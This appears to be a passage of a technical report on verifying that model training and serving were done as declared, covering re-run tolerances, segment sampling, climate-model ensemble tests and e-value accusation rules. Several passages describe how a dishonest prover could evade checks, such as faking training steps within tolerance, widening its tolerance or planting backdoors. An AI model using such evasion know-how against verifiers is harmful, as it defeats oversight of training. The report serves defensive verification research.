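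In some of the dishonest runs, the trainer stopped early and submitted its last real checkpoint for every remaining step. A segment fabricated entirely this way has w′ = w, so its error is exactly 1. Every tolerance was below 1, so every such segment that a verifier re-ran failed the check.

The partly fake segment that passed, with 35 of its 50 steps computed, had an error of 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65. The 15 missing steps would have produced an error of 15/50, or 0.30, if the weights had moved in a straight line at a steady speed, and about √0.30, or 0.55, if they had moved like a random walk. The measured error is close to the random-walk figure, although one segment is not much evidence.

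If the weights move like a random walk, the share of steps a prover can skip at the end of a segment is about δ². A tolerance of 0.65 would let the prover skip 21 of 50 steps, and 0.84 would allow 35. With the strictest tolerance, 0.05, the prover could not skip any. A prover could use this allowance in every segment, and re-running more segments would not help unless the verifier also tightened the tolerance.

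### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a share s of the segments is fake and the verifier re-runs k segments chosen at random. If every fake segment fails when the verifier re-runs it, the prover passes only when all k choices are genuine. The probability of that is at most

(1 − s)^k.

The table compares this bound, for ten segments, with the results that Nguyen and colleagues measured. The ranges cover the three types of network.

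| Share of the run fabricated | Bound on runs that pass | Fabricated runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The highest figure, 49%, is for the CNN. Chance probably explains most of the excess over the bound, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 63%.

To catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the training was faked, the verifier needs to re-run k randomly chosen segments, where 0.9^k ≤ 0.05. The smallest such k is 29, whatever the length of the run. In a run of a million steps, 29 segments of 50 steps are about 0.15% of the work.

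The bound offers little protection against a prover who tampers with a single segment, for instance to plant a backdoor. The verifier's chance of choosing that segment was 1.5–12% in the experiments, and would be 0.05% if the verifier chose ten segments from a run of a million steps.

Re-running more segments also gives an honest prover more chances to fail. If segments failed independently, the 3% false accusation rate for ten CNN segments would rise to about 8% for 29. To keep the rate at 3%, the verifier would need a wider tolerance, which would let more partly fake segments pass.

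The bound also requires that the prover can't predict which segments will be checked. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the prover commit to its checkpoints after each epoch, and that the verifier then choose segments using random numbers generated only after the commitment. If the total number of checks is fixed at ten, a prover who has seen all ten can safely fake the rest of the run. Checking each segment independently with a fixed probability would avoid this. The verifier should also confirm that each segment starts from the weights where the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends at the delivered model. Otherwise the prover could commit to one honest run and deliver a different model.

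### Language models

No one appears to have published a calibrated checkpoint tolerance for a model with billions of weights. Su et al. and Ge et al. calibrated tolerances for training language models, but they compared gradients or single steps, not the weights at the end of a segment. SciCheck's largest network had about 140,000 times fewer weights than a 70-billion-weight model. Large models also use lower-precision arithmetic and spread each step over many GPUs, so a relative error measured on a small network is unlikely to apply to a large one.

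Dolatabadi and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 4 billion weights, and varied the tolerance during training without re-running anything. They flag a worker if its distance from the running average differs from the median of recent distances by more than a set multiple of the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of those distances. The conventional multiple, 1.5, would flag about 4% of honest results if the distances were normally distributed, so they adjust it to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. The tolerance follows the natural changes in training, but it also allows for differences between batches of data, so it would be too wide for a verifier who re-runs the same batch.

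SciCheck's calibration method would be impractical for such models. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of the reference run, while the re-execution took less than 1.5 seconds. Storage would be another obstacle. With Adam and fp32 numbers, one checkpoint of a 70-billion-weight model takes up about 840 gigabytes.

The verifier could use less compute by re-running each chosen segment twice, on two kinds of hardware that the specification permits. Both runs would start from the prover's checkpoint and use the declared data, so the distance between their results would be honest numerical noise even if the prover had cheated. That distance would also reflect the segment's learning rate, optimizer state and curvature. But two runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a dishonest prover might steer training into an unstable region to widen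 its own tolerance. The verifier would therefore need to cap the tolerance at a fraction of the distance the weights move during the segment. Nobody seems to have tested this method on a large model.

The alternative is to make the arithmetic identical, as OPEN-1B does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on "fully deterministic" infrastructure, so exact replay may be practical even for very large models. Hardware faults would then be the main cause of honest differences. The same report cites two studies of memory errors, one that found up to 1 per billion device-hours and one that found up to 30. At those rates, 10,000 devices running for 100 days would average at most 0.02 or 0.7 errors in total.

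Other hardware faults can be harder to recognise. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, introduced faults into the matrix multiplications of language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults looked like ordinary numerical noise, while others caused spikes in the loss or lasting changes to the weights. When a detector flagged a suspicious update, recomputing the latest step largely repaired the damage. A verifier that finds a mismatch could likewise repeat the segment on another machine to check whether its own hardware caused the difference.

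## Ensemble consistency tests in climate modelling

Climate modellers faced a harder version of this problem long before anyone re-ran neural networks to detect tampering. Their models are chaotic, so two runs that start almost identically soon have different weather everywhere. A new computer or a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) changes the rounding, which is enough to make the runs diverge. So modellers have to decide whether the program still simulates the same climate, meaning the same long-term weather statistics.

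The Community Earth System Model (CESM), developed mainly at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) describes how CESM's developers used to check a new machine. They simulated several hundred years on it, usually 400, compared the results with those from a trusted machine, and asked a senior climate scientist for approval. A quicker test from the 1990s limited how fast a tiny change in temperature could grow over the first few days. It stopped working with a newer version of the atmosphere model, in which rounding differences exceeded the limits within a few time steps.

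### The ensemble and the acceptance rule

Baker and colleagues replaced the expert's judgement with a statistical test, CESM-ECT, which compares the new version with an ensemble of runs that differ only by a tiny random change at the start.

1. Run the accepted model 151 times on a trusted machine, for one simulated year each. Change the starting air temperatures by about 10^-14 at random in each run.
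2. Average each output variable over the year and over the globe. Of the atmosphere model's 134 variables, 120 remain after removing those that are redundant or never vary.
3. Subtract each variable's ensemble mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that all variables are on the same scale.
4. Combine the variables into principal components, which are weighted sums that don't correlate with one another across the ensemble. Keep the 50 that vary most.
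5. Run the new version three times and calculate its score on each component, using the means, standard deviations and weights from the ensemble.
6. Count a score as a failure if it is more than two standard deviations from the ensemble mean. Reject the new version if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

Without step 4, one fault could count many times, because 52 of the variables correlate strongly with others. Principal components can also reveal unusual combinations of values. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a run with heavy rain and no clouds, where each value might be normal by itself but the two rarely occur together.

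Baker and colleagues used simulations to choose the numbers in step 6, aiming to reject an unchanged model 0.5% of the time. A simple calculation gives a similar rate. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, each has a 4.6% chance of falling outside the limits. The chance that a component fails in at least two of three runs is then

3 × 0.0455² × 0.9545 + 0.0455³ ≈ 0.6%,

and the chance that at least three of 50 components do so is about 0.35%.

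The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how often the test detects a fault. If a fault shifts three components by two standard deviations each, the test rejects the new version only about 23% of the time. If the shift is three standard deviations each, the rejection rate rises to about 85%.

### Ports and bugs

Baker and colleagues first tried five changes that should be harmless, such as switching compilers, and all five passed. They then changed 11 settings that climate scientists expected to alter the climate. Ten of these versions failed, with 9 to 45 failing components each. The eleventh, which changed how strongly the model smooths its fields horizontally, passed with only one failing component. That setting mainly affects small areas and extremes such as heavy rain, and yearly global averages hide such effects.

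The results for other supercomputers were less clear. Baker and colleagues tried nine set-ups on eight machines. Six passed, and three failed narrowly, with four or five failing components. When they repeated the test on two of the failing machines, Mira and Blue Waters, some sets of runs passed and others failed. The number of failing components also depended on which compiler had produced the ensemble. By contrast, a new Intel compiler with aggressive optimization failed on 38 components. Baker and colleagues decided to avoid it because finding the fault in so much code would have taken too long.

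The test has also exposed real bugs. An early version failed decisively on Mira, and the developers traced the failure to the code that generates random clouds. The error appeared only on machines that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from most computers. Later, they installed new sea-ice code that was supposed to leave the climate unchanged. The new version failed on 19 or 20 components with each of three compilers, while the old one had failed on at most one. An investigation found several errors in the new code and some settings that needed adjusting.

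### Comparing after nine time steps

Simulating a year takes a lot of computing, but Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018) found in *Nine time steps* that four and a half simulated hours are usually enough for the test. Many modellers had thought such an early comparison impossible because differences grow so quickly at first. After about ten steps, the global averages of most variables in a perturbed run match the original run's to only a few digits.

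The test needs some spread between honest runs, or it would reject every new compiler. In 30 perturbed runs, most variables had spread measurably by the ninth time step but still lay within a narrow range, so a real change could stand out before feedbacks in the climate system blurred its effects. The nine-step test also uses values from a single moment, which preserves differences that a yearly average would smooth away. A nine-step run takes about a seventieth as much computation as a one-year run, so an ensemble of 350 takes about as much as five one-year runs.

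For each change, Milroy and colleagues made 30 runs and tested all 4,060 possible groups of three. The two tests usually agreed, and ten of the settings that Baker and colleagues had changed now failed in every group. The table shows some of the exceptions.

| Change to the model | Groups rejected after one year | Groups rejected after nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Different random number generator | 4.7% | 99.4% |
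| Different time-stepping method | 2.5% | 100% |
| Weaker horizontal smoothing | 33.0% | 100% |
| Bare glacier ice reflects no sunlight | 12.8% | 96.3% |
| Surfaces north of 57°N reflect no sunlight | 41.6% | 0.1% |
| Much faster drainage from deep soil | 30.7% | 0.1% |

The nine-step test is very sensitive. The change to glacier ice affected only 0.36% of the grid cells. But the test also rejects changes that don't matter in the long run, such as a new random number generator, and it misses changes whose effects come later. The nine-step runs cover only the first few hours of 1 January, when almost no sunlight falls north of 57°N, so the missing reflection has little effect. The one-year runs include the summer, when sunlight there is nearly constant.

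### Which runs belong in the ensemble

The false positive rate of 0.5% applies to new runs from the same configuration as the ensemble. Honest runs on another machine can fail far more often, as Milroy and colleagues found with fused multiply-add instructions. These calculate a × b + c with one rounding instead of two, so they are usually slightly more accurate. The ensemble came from the Yellowstone supercomputer, whose processors lack these instructions. On its successor, Cheyenne, the nine-step test rejected 92.2% of groups of runs with a set of optimizations that includes the instructions, and 2.1% without that set. On the University of Colorado's Summit, the rates were 77.2% with the instructions and 0.0% without. Mira, which had failed narrowly in 2015, also passed once the instructions were disabled.

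A failure therefore doesn't show that the new version is wrong. Price-Broncucia and colleagues note that it could even be closer to the true physics than the reference. A failure also doesn't identify its cause. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2019) describes how many scientists and engineers spent several months tracing one difference between two supercomputers.

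One remedy is to include more kinds of honest variation in the ensemble. For the one-year test, *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2016) recommends 300 or 453 runs, split equally among three compilers. ESMCI's documentation for the software, *CESM-ECT (CESM Ensemble Consistency Test)*, still recommends 151. For the nine-step test, Milroy and colleagues made 801 runs, randomly drew ensembles of 100 to 750 from them, and tested each ensemble on runs left out of it. They chose 350 because it was the smallest size at which the median false positive rate was below 0.5% and the rate varied little between ensembles.

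Small ensembles cause errors because they give biased estimates of how much each component varies. If λ_i is the true variance of component i, the average estimate from n runs is approximately

λ_i · [1 + (1/n) · Σ λ_j / (λ_i − λ_j)],

where the sum runs over all the other components j. Large variances come out too large and small ones too small. These errors don't cancel, as Price-Broncucia and colleagues explain, because the first kind hides real changes and the second causes false alarms.

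Suppose 100 components have variance 1 and one has variance 0.1. The average estimate of the smaller variance is 0.026 with 151 runs and 0.068 with 350 runs. A limit of two estimated standard deviations is then only 1.0 true standard deviations from the mean with 151 runs, and 1.7 with 350. An honest run would fail on that component at least 30% of the time with 151 runs and at least 10% with 350, instead of 4.6%.

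The cut-off also has to change as a model grows. The number of variables that CESM's atmosphere model outputs by default has roughly doubled since the nine-step test appeared. Price-Broncucia points out in a set of slides that a bigger model has more components and so more chances to fail. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, going from 50 to 100 components raises the false positive rate from 0.35% to 2.3%. Widening the limits from 2 to about 2.14 standard deviations would bring it back down. Price-Broncucia and colleagues now set the cut-off to give the false positive rate they want, and have extended the test to another atmosphere model, MPAS-A.

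### Testing the full output

A nine-step run produces about 1.7 billion numbers, which the test reduces to about a hundred global averages. Baker's team found that averaging erased the effects of some changes to an ocean model. Their separate test for the ocean compares results at each location instead.

Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020), in *HECT*, proposed a more general solution. They would train a classifier, such as a neural network, to tell the new runs from the trusted ones using much more of the output. If the two groups have the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guess from the group sizes. For each run X_i, let r(X_i) be the classifier's estimate of the probability that the run is new, and let π be the actual share of new runs. The test statistic is the average of

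(r(X_i) − π)²

over all runs. It is close to zero when the classifier finds nothing to distinguish the groups. Repeating the calculation with trusted runs in place of the new ones shows how large the statistic can get by chance, which sets the threshold.

Dalmasso and colleagues argue that their method would detect more changes than tests based on principal components and give better guarantees on error rates. The paper only describes planned experiments, so it offers no evidence of either advantage on climate models. A more sensitive test could also make false accusations more common if the ensemble lacks some honest configurations, because the classifier might detect differences caused by an unfamiliar chip rather than by tampering.

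### A port written by an AI agent

*Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro, 2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code translated NICAM, a Japanese atmosphere model, from Fortran to C++ with human review. The new version uses Kokkos, a library that lets the same program run on chips from different manufacturers. The agent worked through about 140,000 lines of Fortran and produced 35,000 lines of C++.

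Ren and colleagues checked the translation at three levels. They first gave each new routine inputs recorded from the Fortran program and compared the outputs. The usual tolerance was a relative error of 10^-13 or an absolute error of 10^-12. They then compared whole runs of 30 or 60 time steps, which showed that the new program failed to reconstruct the surface temperature at the start. The first check had missed this bug because it gave the routines the correct temperature. A verifier who checks a network's operators one at a time on the prover's recorded inputs could miss an error in the same way.

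Finally, they made 100 ten-day runs with each version and compared 59 quantities over the last five days. For each run and quantity, they calculated how many standard deviations the value lay from the Fortran average. For each version, 95.3% of the 5,900 values were within two standard deviations, almost exactly the share expected from a normal distribution.

This is good evidence that the two versions behave alike on these quantities, but the overall percentage is a weak measure. A bug that shifted one quantity by a full standard deviation would have lowered the percentage by only about 0.2 points, whereas that quantity's averages over the two sets of 100 runs would have differed by about seven standard errors. Ren and colleagues also set no rule for rejecting the port, so their comparison has no defined false positive rate.

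### Using ensembles to check neural networks

A verifier could use the same approach for a segment of training. It would rerun the segment a few hundred times from the prover's checkpoint, each time randomly changing the starting weights by about one rounding error. It would record statistics such as the length of each layer's update and use their spread to set limits with a chosen false positive rate. The verifier wouldn't need a theory of how rounding errors grow. SciCheck's check on gradient statistics is a simpler version that uses one reference run.

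An ensemble made only by randomly changing the starting weights would not be enough. In climate models, random changes to the starting state did not reproduce the consistent shift caused by fused multiply–add, and tensor cores that cut off digits could cause a similar shift in neural networks. The ensemble would therefore need real runs on every permitted chip and kernel.

The length of the segment also matters. If it has too few steps, honest runs might be nearly identical on the verifier's machine, which would make the limits too tight for other hardware. If it has too many, the spread among honest runs could hide tampering. A verifier could use the nine-step results as a guide and look for a length at which most statistics have begun to vary but still lie in a narrow range. That length would have to be measured for each model and stage of training.

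Climate modellers can also run a new version three times, whereas a prover normally reports one run. With a single run, 2.3 of 50 components on average would fall outside two standard deviations by chance. To keep false accusations below 0.5%, the verifier would have to accept up to seven failing components and would therefore miss more tampering.

A bigger difference is that nobody porting a climate model wants a faulty version to pass. Milroy and colleagues came closest to this when they looked for changes that the nine-step test would miss and the one-year test would catch. None of the changes suggested by climate scientists and software engineers did so, but Milroy and colleagues then designed two that did, the changes to northern reflection and deep soil. A dishonest prover who knew the test could also design a change that it would miss, for instance by raising some weights and lowering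 others so that every average stayed the same. Choosing the statistics at random after the prover has committed to its result would make this harder.

Even accurately reported statistics can't show that the prover performed the declared run. Each member of a climate ensemble has different weather, and the test is meant to accept them all. Similarly, a trainer who shuffled the data differently, or reused a model trained for another client with the same settings, might well pass. Comparing the final weights directly would easily detect the different shuffling, because data order affects the weights far more than the choice of GPU does. A backdoor that responds to one rare phrase could also leave the average statistics almost unchanged.

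Ensemble tests are therefore better suited to checking the verifier's own software. A verifier who moves the prover's program to a different chip has to check that the program still works there, and nobody is trying to deceive anyone in that case. In *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling*, Altuntas, Baker and colleagues (2025) recommend ensemble tests for this kind of change, which shouldn't affect the conclusions, but warn that no amount of testing can prove the absence of bugs.

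## From failed comparisons to an accusation

A verifier that makes thousands of comparisons will see some fail even if every prover is honest, so it needs a rule for when failures justify an accusation.

### What a rejection means

The null hypothesis is the claim that a statistical test tries to disprove. For Karvonen and colleagues, it is that the provider followed the specification and that any discrepancies come purely from benign numerical noise. The honest set makes "benign" precise. If R(S) again stands for the runs that a specification S permits, the null hypothesis is

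H0: the prover carried out some run r in R(S) and reported its result.

When the verifier tests H0, it also assumes that the calibration covered the prover's set-up and that the re-run was correct. The false accusation rate depends on both assumptions. A rejection can therefore mean that the prover departed from S, that the calibration missed a permitted set-up, or that the verifier's machine made an error. An honest run can also be rejected because its discrepancy happened to be unusually large.

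Even a real departure from the specification may not be deliberate. H0 is false if the serving software has a bug, a chip is faulty, or the prover runs a library version that the specification doesn't allow. The prover may not know about any of these.

A rejection also doesn't show that the answers got worse. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measures typical and extreme differences between a company's version of a model and a reference. Neither measure was strongly associated with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But pronounced extreme differences coincided with a falling pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a test of longer tasks, so they may matter more for such tasks.

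### A thousand chances to fail

If an honest prover fails each check with probability p, and m checks are independent, the probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

For 1,000 checks at 0.1% each, this is 63%. A verifier who accuses after any single failure would accuse most honest provers.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false accusation by the number of checks. To keep that chance at or below 1% over 1,000 checks, each check gets a false-accusation rate of 0.001%. For normally distributed distances, this moves the threshold from 3.1 to 4.3 standard deviations above the honest mean. In the earlier example with two distributions, missed fraud per check would rise from 7% to 19%. Guaranteeing the 0.001% rate by using the largest calibration distance as the threshold would also take 99,999 honest runs.

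Counting failures can be less wasteful than a Bonferroni correction. If an honest prover has a 0.1% chance of failing each check, it averages one failure in 1,000 checks and has six or more only about 0.06% of the time. But the 0.06% figure assumes that the checks are independent, which a Bonferroni correction does not require.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose one honest prover in 1,000 uses a permitted kernel that nobody calibrated, and this kernel pushes every result past the tolerance. The false accusation rate for one check is then 0.1%. The chance of ten failures in a row is also 0.1%, because a prover who fails once will fail every time. If checks were independent, it would be 10^-30.

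Repeating the same computation on the same machines therefore adds almost no evidence, though it can expose a temporary hardware fault. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) show in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that repeating a prompt to a language model likewise adds no evidence when the model always picks its highest-scoring token, since each repetition gives the same answer.

New prompts help only partly. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that requests to one service can share routing or serving conditions, which makes their p-values dependent. (A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.) The paper combines them with the Cauchy combination test, which averages

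tan((0.5 − p)π)

over the p-values and converts the average back into a single p-value. If ten checks each give p = 0.01, the combined value is still 0.01. Fisher's method, which assumes independence, would give about 3 in 100 billion. The Cauchy test is much safer when all ten results may have one cause, though it wastes evidence when they don't.

The verifier can also change the conditions between checks. If two checks fail on different kinds of hardware, with different kernels and inputs, fewer innocent explanations can account for both failures than if they had occurred on one machine.

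### When most accusations are wrong

Most accusations can be wrong even when the false accusation rate is low. Suppose one run in 1,000 is tampered with, and the verifier catches 99% of tampered runs and wrongly rejects 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 runs, it catches 99 of the 100 tampered runs and rejects 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so 99 of its 1,098 accusations, or 9%, are right.

Lowering the false accusation rate to one in 10,000 would raise the share of accusations that are correct to 91%, if detection stayed at 99%. Adding a second check with the same error rates as the existing one would do as well, but only if the two checks' errors were independent. If half the honest runs that failed the first check also failed the second, only 16% of accusations based on failing both would be correct.

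Nobody knows the rate of tampering, which depends on what counts as tampering. In one 2024 survey of companies selling access to language models, about a third of the services differed measurably from the published model. If departures from the published model are that common, most rejections may be caused by one. Deliberate fraud is probably much rarer, so a rejection would be weak evidence of it.

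### Evidence that accumulates

A verifier that watches a provider for months would like to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but ordinary statistical tests don't allow this. If the verifier calculates a p-value after every check and stops the first time it falls below 5%, it will accuse far more than 5% of honest providers, and nearly all of them if it continues long enough.

E-values avoid the problem. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines an e-value as a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. It works like the payout of a fair bet against the prover. The verifier starts with 1 unit of money and stakes everything it has on each check, so its wealth is the product of the payouts. If the prover is honest, the verifier can't expect to make a profit.

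The simplest e-value, as *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) explains, is a likelihood ratio. Suppose an honest prover fails 1% of checks and a particular kind of cheat fails 5.5%. A failure multiplies the evidence by 5.5/1 = 5.5, and a pass multiplies it by 94.5/99 = 0.955. For an honest prover, the average factor is

0.01 × 5.5 + 0.99 × 0.955 = 1.

Write M_n for the product after n checks. Ville's inequality states that, under the null hypothesis,

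P(M_n ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and stops on reaching 10,000 had more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting there, the expected wealth would exceed 1, which a fair bet doesn't allow. The verifier can therefore look at the wealth after every check, stop at any point and still falsely accuse at most 1 in 10,000 honest provers.

Against the cheat in this example, the natural logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.05 per check. Statisticians call the unit a nat, and 0.05 nats is growth of about 5%. Since ln 10,000 is 9.21, the verifier needs about

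9.21 / 0.05 ≈ 184 checks.

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) derives this kind of relationship in general, showing that the stopping time grows with ln(1/α) divided by the information in each observation. The number of checks needed varies a lot, with a standard deviation of roughly 100 here, because most of the evidence comes from a few failures.

The chance that an accusation is right also depends on how common cheating is. If one prover in 1,000 cheats in this way, evidence of 10,000 to 1 leaves odds of about 10 to 1 that the accused prover cheated, or a 91% chance. A verifier who makes accusations at 10,000 to 1 and monitors 1,000 honest provers has up to a 10% chance of accusing at least one of them.

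A calibration error can make this test practically certain to accuse an honest prover if monitoring continues. If an honest prover on an unfamiliar chip fails 3% of checks instead of the expected 1%, the evidence against it grows by 0.006 nats per check on average. It will reach a factor of 10,000 (about 9.2 nats) after about 1,500 checks.

The test also has no rule for clearing a prover. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) contrasts this one-sided design with Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test, which can stop by either accepting or rejecting the null hypothesis. In the example, a verifier willing to miss 5% of cheats could accept a prover once the evidence falls to about 0.05. An honest prover would reach that point after roughly 100 checks. A client waiting to pay for a finished training run needs such an endpoint, but a company monitoring its own servers may not.

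### A sequential test on re-run language models

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a sequential test for detecting intruders who leak data through the choice of words in a server's responses. Like Token-DiFR, the test re-runs each request with the same random seed and compares the tokens. In four models, honest re-runs changed only 0.4–1.75% of tokens, but 41–87% of responses contained at least one changed token.

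They count responses, not tokens, so the tokens within a response needn't be independent. For each response, the test records whether any token changed even though the verifier's top two candidates were more than a set distance apart. It does this for seven distances. If q is the highest plausible honest rate of such an event, and A is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, the evidence is multiplied by

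1 + λ(A − q).

The stake λ depends only on earlier responses and is at most 0.5/q. For q = 2% and the largest stake, an event multiplies the evidence by 25.5 and a response without one halves it, so the average multiplier for an honest server is again 1. The verifier then averages the evidence from the seven distances, because an average of e-values remains valid however strongly they depend on one another, while a product may not.

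The value of q comes from 125 honest responses, with a margin for chance so large that an event that never occurred in those responses still gets a q of 5.6%. The verifier raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 200, which limits false alarms to 0.5%, and allows another 0.5% for the possibility that the calibration underestimates some q.

For each model, none of the 1,000 simulated honest streams of 250 responses set off an alarm. A rule that raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous flagged 98–100% of honest streams. However, the simulations drew repeatedly from a limited set of responses, so they are weak evidence about honest servers with other set-ups. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues state that the guarantee requires the same model, serving software and mix of prompts as in the calibration.

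### Accusing a provider from its text alone

Some tests compare the distribution of a provider's answers with that of a trusted copy of the model, and need neither the random seed nor any intermediate values.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, draw an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by the number of positions where they have the same token or character. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

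average similarity within the provider's answers + average similarity within the reference answers − 2 × average similarity between the two groups.

Repeatedly drawing both groups from the reference model shows how large the difference between them gets by chance. With 25 prompts and a 5% false accusation rate, the test had a median power (the probability of rejecting a model that differs) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing fp16 from fp32.

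In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies. They accepted a service if it matched either the fp32 or the fp16 version of the published weights, which keeps the false accusation rate at its nominal level but lowers the test's power. They set that rate at 1%, divided by three for models tested on three sets of prompts, and failed a service only if the test rejected it in at least five of ten repetitions. Eleven services failed, far more than chance would explain.

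The results don't show why the outputs differed. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That distance suggests a different model, but Perplexity's answers also varied less than the reference answers, which a change in sampling settings could cause.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that requests only one answer per prompt, which makes it harder for a provider to notice. The verifier generates 100 answers to the same prompt with its own copy of the model. To score each answer, including the provider's, it finds each token's position in the copy's list of tokens, ordered from most to least likely, and averages the logarithms of these positions. It then ranks the provider's answer among the 100 by score and scales the rank to between 0 and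 1. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly over that range, and a Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from that.

Zhu and colleagues simulated providers who replaced anywhere from none to all of their answers, then averaged the power over that range. The table shows the results with 100 requests.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
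| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The tests were set to reject 5% of honest providers, so an average of 0.05 is no better than chance. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions.

Honest hardware changes also caused rejections. When the same model ran on an A100 instead of an A6000, the rank test rejected it in 6–9% of trials and the MMD test in 8–14%, compared with the expected 5%. Approximations in the tests may explain part of the excess. A formatting difference caused far more rejections. One service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test rejected it every time. Restoring the space cut the rate to 21%.

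Zhu and colleagues did not try their test on a provider who knows how it works. The test also requires a local copy of the model, so customers can't use it on models with secret weights.

### When honest services really do differ

The null hypothesis of both tests is that the provider's answers follow a particular distribution, or one of two. Many honest services would violate this hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues asked models for random digits and coin flips, which different models produce with different biases. They could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of companies serving the same open model, and attributed this to differences in quantization and kernels. Whether these companies broke a promise depends on what they advertised.

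*API-TAIL* (2026) tests a broader null hypothesis, which allows 16–19 honest configurations with different temperatures, sampling limits, system prompts and repetition penalties, and its threshold has to accept all of them. If the configurations had not included repetition penalties, the test would have rejected the service run by the model's own developer.

With thresholds this broad and 200 requests, the rank test and the MMD test both had zero power against a provider who replaced 10% of answers. *API-TAIL* first adjusts for temperature across the whole batch, then counts the individual answers that remain very surprising under the declared model. For each of 26 honest services, it rejected at most 6.9% of audits. Against the same 10% substitution, its power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, but in one it was zero even with 400 requests. These error rates suit a screening test, but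 an accusation would need much stronger evidence.

*SLICE* (2026) applies e-values to this kind of audit, using the random-number prompts from Zhang and colleagues. It checks simulated streams of answers in which a cheaper model replaced the expected one for some of the answers. The two models' usual answers hardly overlapped, so a single answer was strong evidence of which model had written it. Two closely related models would take more answers to tell apart.

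### What to do after a failure

A verifier can respond to a failed check in stages, each designed to rule out some innocent explanations before the prover faces serious consequences.

The verifier should first repeat its own calculation on a second machine, then re-run the computation on the prover's declared hardware and software. Matching the set-up removes most honest noise. The prover should have recorded its chip, library version and kernels before the check, because otherwise it could choose whichever set-up best explained the mismatch. At this stage, the verifier has grounds only to ask questions.

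If the mismatch remains, a third party can repeat the comparison with its own machines and copy of the software. The third party should not know which result came from the prover. This check guards against a faulty or dishonest verifier, but two parties who use the same flawed calibration will make the same mistake.

The next step is to narrow the fault to one segment, layer or operator. This often reveals an ordinary cause, such as a missing space or an old chat template. A provider with secret weights could instead prove its results for the disputed requests, as *IMMACULATE* proposes for randomly chosen ones. Such proofs are slow, but producing a few would be practical.

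The table continues the example of 100,000 runs. It assumes the three further stages clear 90%, 80% and 75% of the honest runs that reach them, and almost none of the tampered ones. These rates are illustrative, since no published study seems to have measured them.

| After this stage | Tampered runs left | Honest runs left | Share tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Re-run on declared hardware | 98 | 100 | 49% |
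| Third party | 97 | 20 | 83% |
| Narrowing the fault | 97 | 5 | 95% |

E-values suit this process because the verifier can decide to collect more evidence after seeing the first result, then multiply the old e-value by the new one. With ordinary p-values, the verifier would have to plan the extra stages in advance or start again with fresh data.

The accusation should claim only what the evidence supports. A mismatch that remains after every stage can show that the prover didn't run the declared computation. The verifier should say that the prover served a cheaper model only after showing that the cheaper model reproduces the results. An accusation of deliberate fraud needs evidence of intent, for example that the prover used the right model only for requests that looked like audits.

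### Strict or lenient

A strict threshold makes most sense where a small change can do serious harm, as with a backdoor in a model's weights. A more lenient threshold lets larger changes go undetected. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) studies whether a published 4-bit model came from the declared original. Because computers can produce slightly different files even without tampering, the smallest detectable change was between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, and it grew with the range of computers the verifier had to allow. In a model with 8 billion weights, 0.2% is 16 million. A strict threshold also encourages provers to declare their set-ups and use deterministic kernels.

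The case for leniency is strongest where tampering is rare, hardware is varied and an accusation does serious harm. A provider could lose customers because a driver update led to a false accusation. Frequent false alarms may also teach the verifier's staff to ignore real ones, and smaller companies might have to buy the same chips as the verifier to avoid suspicion.

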